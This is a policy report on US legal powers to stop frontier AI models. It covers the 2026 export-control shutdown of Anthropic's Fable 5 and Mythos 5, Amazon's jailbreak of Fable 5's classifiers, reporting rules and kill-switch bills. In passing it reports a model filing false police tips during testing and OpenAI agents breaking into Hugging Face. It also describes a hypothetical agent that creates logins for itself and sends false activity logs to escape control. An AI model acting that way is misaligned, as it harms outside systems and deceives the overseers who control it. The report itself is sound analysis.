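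The delay occurred even though Anthropic was already searching its cybersecurity tests for incidents that summer. Submitting a false tip through a public website does not involve breaking into anything and looks much like normal use, so a company watching carefully for hacking could still miss a model that was sending false information to the police.

Anthropic responded by voluntarily suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a much broader step than the one it had taken in July. A company that can test its models only on copies of websites learns less about how the models behave on real ones, where many customers want to use them. Customers may then be the first to encounter problems that appear only on the live internet. But Anthropic could keep selling its models throughout the suspension, so it did not have to give up its revenue.

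## What happened when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off its models?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, which bars a named technology from reaching foreign persons without a license. The directive covered two models that customers were already using. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but turned off both models for everyone on the evening of June 12, 2026. The department lifted the control 18 days later.

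### A launch after voluntary testing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company offered it only to a few trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. It relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

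In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company had warned at launch that people would probably find narrower tricks.

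No law required Anthropic to let the government test the models. Trump's June 2 executive order, issued a week before the launch, had set up a voluntary system that gave officials up to 30 days to review a new model. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement and that the government had not yet published the system's procedures. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release several times and that the officials had not objected. Administration officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to honor the order, but it is hard to say what that would have involved without published procedures.

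### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

The government acted after a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon may have shared this information against its own financial interest, since the warning could have hurt its investment. But Amazon declined to discuss the details, and its motives are not public.

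Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened on Friday, June 12:

| Eastern time | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the new model | A request |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A demand, with no known written order behind it |
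| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes ran out with the models still online | |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter | A binding order |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 | |

Anthropic therefore took a little over four and a half hours to comply with the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also talking to officials that evening, so the technical work may have taken less time. HSF Kramer describes the 90 minutes as the deadline for complying with the directive, but a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials set that deadline by telephone hours before the letter arrived. If the source is right, Anthropic let the telephone deadline pass and acted only after it received a written order.

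### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Export controls traditionally cover goods and technical information that leave the country. They also include a "deemed export" rule, under which a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the sharing happens inside the United States. A foreign person is generally anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

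The Commerce Department can apply these controls to a single company through an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not comply just by blocking access from other countries, because the letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people signed up with little more than an email address and a registration form that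 did not ask about nationality, and could easily disguise their location. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by turning the models off for Americans too.

Officials seem to have wanted this result. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reading the letter and realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also concluded that the government wanted to block the release for everyone and used export controls to do it.

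The same method might not work next time. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If the company can identify foreign users, a similar order would cut them off and leave the model running for Americans. That would do little if the model itself were attacking other systems from an American data center. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an order barring foreign employees could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

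### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic objected that the government had not specified its security concern in the letter and had described the evidence only verbally. The company believed the concern came from Amazon's report, in which researchers had asked Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said on June 12 that the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over such a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

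Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on June 30, 2026, added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then, Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading rival models had the same weakness.

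The government argued that Anthropic had released an unusually dangerous model with safeguards that failed. Amazon had bypassed some of them within two days of the launch. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An administration official told Axios that the order applied only to Anthropic because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Officials also wanted time to strengthen the government's own defenses, which one of them said could take a few weeks.

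Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It does not rule out that someone could have developed the technique further and unlocked abilities that the weaker models lack. Officials said the government had run its own tests, but it does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found anything worse than Amazon did.

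### Would the order have survived in court?

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The Commerce Department had relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

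Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a model counts as an export. A user in Toronto who types a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

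The order was also very broad. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a broad license requirement. But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

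Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the government's authority "plausible". The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer might count as technology if it helped someone build a hacking tool. But that argument applies only to dangerous answers, so to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

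Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another argument, that giving a foreign company access to a model might amount to handing over the technology if the company can copy the model by training on its answers (distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a model's answers a deemed export.

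No judge ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing. The blanket ban looked legally vulnerable, but courts often defer to the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) therefore warned against assuming that the government would lose. It noted that commentators had confidently predicted a quick defeat for the Pentagon in an earlier dispute with Anthropic, but that case was still going on.

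### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not carry out reliably. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally applied the label on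 March 3.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

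A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June order. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, which gave the company reason to doubt that the government was acting only on technical grounds.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. One of its founders, Tom Brown, went through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists. According to the US official quoted by Axios, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the NSA found the company's first changes inadequate, so it made more. Anthropic said that researchers at the testing center considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible if the researchers thought the safeguards good overall but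 still wanted Anthropic to close this gap.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The government restored access in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to selected partners. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. On June 30 the department dropped the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day.

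Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic gave a more detailed list of commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
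- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic did not describe these commitments as legally binding. But the Commerce Department could send another letter at any time, so the company has a strong reason to keep them.

### What the shutdown cost customers

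Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage. But some had already built their work around Fable 5, although it had been available for only three days. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a programming project that its writer had to abandon partway through because the older models made more mistakes on it. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. That is a strong claim, since Legion had used the model for at most three days and wanted a judge to act quickly.

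Paying subscribers also lost most of a two-week trial. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in several plans at no extra cost through June 22, but subscribers had it for only about three days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for another week, for up to half of each subscriber's usual weekly limit. The organizations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks, although the government was trying to protect such systems from attack.

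Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published an estimate of the total cost. Anthropic had other reasons to settle quickly. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the share sale, as could the risk of the government turning off the company's models again.

### Did Anthropic refuse a request first?

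The June order shows that the government can make a large AI developer withdraw a major product within hours. Anthropic still controlled the model and was willing to obey an order it disputed. The best evidence of whether it would have acted voluntarily is what happened before the letter arrived.

Sacks said that before the order, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Bove, citing Politico, reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had initially dismissed the problem and declined to act on it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

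Both accounts could be true if Anthropic offered to work on the safeguards but would not take the models offline in the meantime. The models were still running when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so Anthropic had not done what officials say they asked. This is probably a case of a developer declining a costly request and then obeying an order to do the same thing.

The episode is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in a clear emergency. The company thought the danger was minor and had no reports of anyone being hurt, and its source said officials gave no details in the 1 p.m. call. A developer shown that its model was shutting down hospitals might respond differently. But Anthropic also had a great deal to lose by agreeing that the danger was serious, and a developer with as much to lose in a real emergency could make an honest mistake about the evidence.

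Anthropic had been more accommodating a few weeks earlier, when it stood to lose only one customer. The White House had learned that a foreign organization with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, and Anthropic ended that access. The White House says it had threatened export controls, while the source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat.

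Two weeks after the order, OpenAI complied with a broader request from the administration to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations. Compliance was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, so its decision is weak evidence of how it would have answered without that threat. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House.

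Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, warned that the order might also discourage AI developers from being transparent with the government, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had let officials test its models before the launch and still lost the right to offer them. Another developer might conclude that early testing offers little protection and share less, or it might share more, hoping to avoid a sudden order. Anthropic's later promises of greater access fit the second possibility, although it made them while its models were offline or had only just been cleared to return.

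Developers would find that choice easier if they knew what would lead the government to act. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the administration to replace its case-by-case decisions with a written process for reviewing models. Amodei had gone further a few days before the letter arrived, arguing that the government should have the power to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

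## What else can the government order, and what new powers are proposed?

No federal law plainly lets officials order an AI developer to switch off a model. The Commerce Department got that result in June 2026 only by using an export rule. Several emergency laws might also apply to a developer or a cloud provider, but Congress wrote them for other problems. Members of Congress, Anthropic and California have proposed new powers designed for AI.

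### Emergency laws written for other purposes

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The action would promote the national defense | The president or an agency acting for the president | Hours to days | Whether a law about supplying goods can stop a service |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least largely from abroad | The president, usually acting through the Treasury or Commerce Department | Same day | Whether an American company's AI failure is a foreign threat |
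| Section 706 of the Communications Act | War or a threat of war for wired networks, or a wider range of emergencies for radio | The president | Same day | Whether a data center is a communications facility |
| Court injunction | A valid legal claim and harm that money cannot repair | A judge | Hours at best, usually days | Which law the developer has broken |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The government mostly uses it to move its own orders ahead of other customers'. After a disaster, Commerce Department rules can give a company as little as six hours to accept or reject such an order. Under the act, national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so responding to an AI system that was attacking hospitals or power companies might qualify.

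The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing something, which is the closest the act comes to a shutdown power. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to hold back exports of masks and gloves so that the government could distribute scarce supplies. An order to withdraw a dangerous AI model would not distribute anything, so a judge might decide that the government was regulating a product, which Congress had not authorized.

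The government would have a stronger legal case for ordering a cloud company to give emergency responders computing power ahead of paying customers. President Biden also issued an order in 2023 that relied on the act to make AI developers report their largest training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The powers to set priorities, allocate supplies and demand information expire unless Congress renews them.

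The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. After declaring an emergency, the president can block transactions involving property in which a foreign person has an interest. If foreign criminals stole a model and ran it on rented American servers, the Treasury could forbid every American company to deal with the criminals. The act is poorly suited to a model that belongs to an American company and escapes from an American test. Foreign customers might satisfy the foreign-interest requirement, but the threat would still have started in the United States.

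The act also stops the president from regulating the exchange of "informational materials". Federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020 partly for that reason. A developer could argue that its model's answers are informational materials too.

Section 706 dates from 1934. After issuing the required proclamation, the president can close radio stations or, in a war or threat of war, "any facility or station for wire communication". A president might try to disconnect a data center from the internet this way. The center's lawyers would reply that its computers mainly process information rather than transmit it, and that an AI accident is not a threat of war. An order to the telephone companies that connect the center would avoid the first objection, but it could cut off every other business with computers in the building. No president appears to have used Section 706 to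 shut down any part of the internet.

An injunction avoids the question of presidential power, but whoever seeks one needs a legal claim. The laws that Microsoft uses against botnets are poorly suited to a case against an AI developer. The federal government has one unusual argument, based on an 1895 decision in which the Supreme Court let it obtain an injunction against striking railroad workers without a specific statute because they were obstructing the mail and interstate commerce. A model disabling payment networks in several states might count as a similar obstruction, but no court appears to have applied the decision to software.

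State officials can sue as well. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). He filed about four months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the suit will be a better test of liability than of how quickly a court can stop a model. Even so, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that if private companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown would be through the courts.

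### How competitors could act together

Another part of the Defense Production Act protects companies that make a "voluntary agreement" with the government to act together. It may be more useful in an AI emergency because it does not force anyone to act.

Competitors need this protection because antitrust law restricts what they can do together. Suppose three cloud companies agree to refuse service to one AI developer. In ordinary times that could be an illegal boycott, and the developer could sue all three. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 sharing law would not clearly cover their agreement.

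To set up a voluntary agreement, an official acting for the president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it. The official then consults the attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and invites companies to meetings run by government representatives. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreement can last up to five years, and the companies can add detailed plans of action for particular emergencies.

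A company that follows the agreement can use it as a defense if someone sues it under antitrust law or for breaking a contract. The contract defense could matter a lot to a cloud provider, whose customers pay for reliable service. The protection does not cover companies that use the meetings to fix prices. Any company may decline to join.

FEMA used this process during the pandemic. It held a public meeting on a proposed agreement in May 2020, and the final version took effect in August. Medical suppliers could then share information about shortages and decide together where to send protective equipment. Shipping companies provide vessels to the military in a crisis under similar but much older agreements with the Maritime Administration.

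Three months is too long to wait in an AI emergency, so the companies would need to finish the agreement beforehand. Developers and cloud providers could settle who may request a disconnection, what evidence the requester must provide, and how a customer gets its service back. No such agreement for AI appears to exist. The part of the act that allows such agreements is permanent, so officials could start work on one even if Congress let the other powers lapse.

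### Where operators must obey at once

A few organizations called reliability coordinators monitor large regions of the power grid and can give binding instructions to the utilities in them. Federal reliability standards require a utility to comply, even when doing so would cost it money, unless it physically cannot or complying would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

Texas utilities received such instructions during a winter storm in February 2021, when power plants failed in the cold as demand for heating rose. At 1:20 a.m. on February 15, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, began telling utilities to cut off customers. At the worst point, they had disconnected about 20,000 megawatts of demand. ERCOT later said the grid had come within five minutes of an uncontrolled collapse that could have left Texas without power for weeks. The outages did great harm, and the state linked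 246 deaths to the storm.

Air traffic control works in a similar way. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders a ground stop, planes bound for the affected area stay at their departure airports. Airlines may complain later, but pilots have to follow controllers' instructions unless they face an emergency in the air. On September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney, on his first day as the FAA's national operations manager, stopped all departures and then ordered about 4,500 planes to land at the nearest airport. He gave the landing order within minutes of hearing that a plane had hit the Pentagon, without waiting for permission from the White House.

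Both systems depend on monitoring and regular use as well as legal authority. Grid operators see the grid's frequency change from second to second and know roughly when it will become dangerous. The FAA can see the planes and speak to their pilots. Grid operators and the FAA also regularly give smaller versions of these orders, so companies know who will call and what to do. Government officials have no comparable view of what AI models are doing inside a developer's network.

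The cost of obeying is also easier to settle in these industries. Eleven days after the 2001 attacks, Congress gave airlines up to $5 billion for their losses, including those from the grounding. A 2015 law lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders if the president declares that an attack threatens the grid, and gives power companies a way to recover their costs.

Officials could not simply use the grid rules to turn off an AI system, because grid operators disconnect customers to keep electricity flowing, not because of what a customer's computers are doing. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new data centers and other very large customers to be ready to cut their demand in a grid emergency, but these customers can usually keep running on their own generators. Colgan and colleagues found that on-site backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection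 in two recent events. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system quickly.

### The protocol for shutting down mobile networks

The government's procedure for switching off mobile phone service is somewhere between a request and an order. It grew out of a confused response to the London bombings of July 2005. Authorities in New York cut off mobile service in four road tunnels without warning the carriers or the public, because they feared someone might use a phone to set off a bomb.

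The next year, the federal government adopted a protocol called Standard Operating Procedure 303. A state's homeland security officials decide whether to ask for a shutdown, which may cover a single tunnel or an entire metropolitan area. They contact the national coordinating center for communications, which is now part of CISA. The center checks that the caller is genuine, asks questions to test whether the shutdown is necessary, and then notifies the carriers. It uses a similar process to restore service.

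The published parts of the protocol do not identify a law that a carrier would break by refusing. A carrier would probably comply anyway, because a verified call about a possible bomb leaves little time to argue and the carrier would not want to be blamed for an explosion. Civil liberties groups worry that a shutdown also stops people from calling for help or organizing a protest. The Department of Homeland Security has kept most of the protocol secret, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld its right to do so.

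Verifying the caller would be especially useful for AI, because someone impersonating an official could persuade a cloud company to turn off a competitor's service or a hospital's computers. But the AI version would need more public rules than the mobile protocol has, because a frontier model's customers could lose service for weeks.

### What AI developers must report

Officials can request or order a shutdown only if they know that something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A California State Assembly committee said the aim was to make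 sure officials track severe events and deal with them in time.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they entered Hugging Face, so the law may not have required a report.

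Even if the law did apply, it would have allowed OpenAI to report later than it voluntarily did. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, while a 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4. The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so the law would not have shortened the nine days before the discovery. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give the state power to stop the model after receiving a report.

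New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance. Under the code, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, but the reports go to European officials.

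The federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure was still unfinished in September 2026. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The rule may leave a gap for AI, because it concerns attacks on a company's own systems. If an AI model broke into the systems of a hospital covered by the rule, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the model's developer might not have to report anything unless the model had also compromised the developer's own network.

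### Three proposals for stopping a model

On July 23, 2026, two House members, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face two days earlier. The bill text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the sponsors had drafted at least that version before the public knew about the intrusion.

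The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off users' access, or suspend a particular account. The definition includes companies that offer such a system as a hosted service, so it might cover a large cloud provider as well as the developer. Lieu has said the bill would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

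Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that was evading its developer's controls. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no other agency could suspend a model.

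California's proposal would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified procedures for turning off their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost reported that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The proposal came from a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice in September.

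| Clause | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, through CISA's director, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | An emergency, still to be defined in a bill |
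| What officials could stop | One account, all access or the whole system, in proportion to the incident | A model's release or use | A dangerous model, and the use of AI to design more powerful AI |
| How the company can object | Petition within 48 hours and go to an appeals court within 60 days, while still obeying | Contest the government's case in court | Still to be defined in a bill |
| Incident reports | By the company, within 15 days of learning of the incident | By outside evaluators, within 72 hours of finishing an assessment that finds an imminent risk | By the company, within 48 hours |
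| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, not law | A draft that Anthropic has promised to revise | Recommendations, with no law yet |

Suppose a model breaks into 300 hospitals' computers and has already caused $200 million in damage, and doctors expect about 20 patients to die if it continues. Homeland Security could order a shutdown that day under the Kill Switch Act, because the damage has passed $100 million. Under Anthropic's draft, a court could not block the model unless the government showed that the risk was much greater than this.

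Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary can act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", so evidence that a model is about to cause one would not be enough. The Act's definition of loss of control partly makes up for this, because it includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company could have argued that the exclusion applied. Homeland Security could have replied that the test stopped being structured when the agents reached somebody else's servers. The bill does not settle this, although most known incidents in 2026 happened during testing.

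A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The fine alone might not deter a company whose model earned $30 million a day, because keeping the model online would still be profitable. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue for a court order, but that would involve a judge in the emergency. The bill offers the company no compensation for lost sales, even if the order was a mistake.

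None of the proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce their bill after that. Anthropic has only circulated a draft of its text. California's legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

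California's plan could also conflict with federal legislation. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and Hashim notes that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Newsom, by contrast, asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

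### Who decides, what stops, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) identified three questions that lawmakers had left "dangerously unclear": who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when its use would be justified.

The first question is partly about trust in whichever administration is in power. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the Kill Switch Act's shutdown power. A federal judge had found that the same administration retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. An official who disliked a company could call a minor fault a loss of control, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. The decision would also go through CISA, which has lost many of the staff it would need to judge the evidence.

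Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a dangerous model. His bill would require a report to Congress explaining each order and would let the company challenge it in court. Officials have already shown that they will force a model offline under a law written for something else, so refusing to pass a new law would not by itself prevent misuse. But the company's right to challenge an order would be more useful if the court had to rule within days, and the bill sets no deadline.

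Anthropic's draft guards against political misuse by requiring a judge's approval first. Critics say this makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm the public might suffer without one. He thinks a court order would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

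Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, has a different objection. The evaluators would not need a license, and he expects them to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would set standards for evaluators.

Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been recommending since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. The company has reason to fear sudden orders after what happened in June, but the same protections would help a developer that was wrong about the danger.

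Deciding what to turn off is partly an engineering problem. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches* that people can intervene in many ways, from blocking one internet address to disconnecting an entire data center. A developer can cut off a criminal who is using its model through an ordinary account, but stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several companies to act at once. Officials would have to find out where the harm was coming from, choose the least disruptive way to stop it, and know whom to call.

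Supporters of the Kill Switch Act can point out that Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to prepare gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether turning off a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

These measures depend on the developer still controlling the system. Colgan and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't. A developer licenses a model to a smaller firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a rented data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates new logins for itself and sends the firm false activity logs. The original developer cannot turn the agent off, and the firm may earn too little from the agent for the Kill Switch Act to apply. Officials would need to reach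 the data center's operator, but the researchers found that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

Deciding when to act is also difficult. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control could cover a coding assistant that ignored a restriction on which files it could open. Orders must be proportionate, which should prevent officials from shutting down the whole model over that, but the company would have to obey an order before disputing it. Anthropic's thresholds are much clearer, but applying them requires predicting deaths or damage when investigators know least about what a model is doing.

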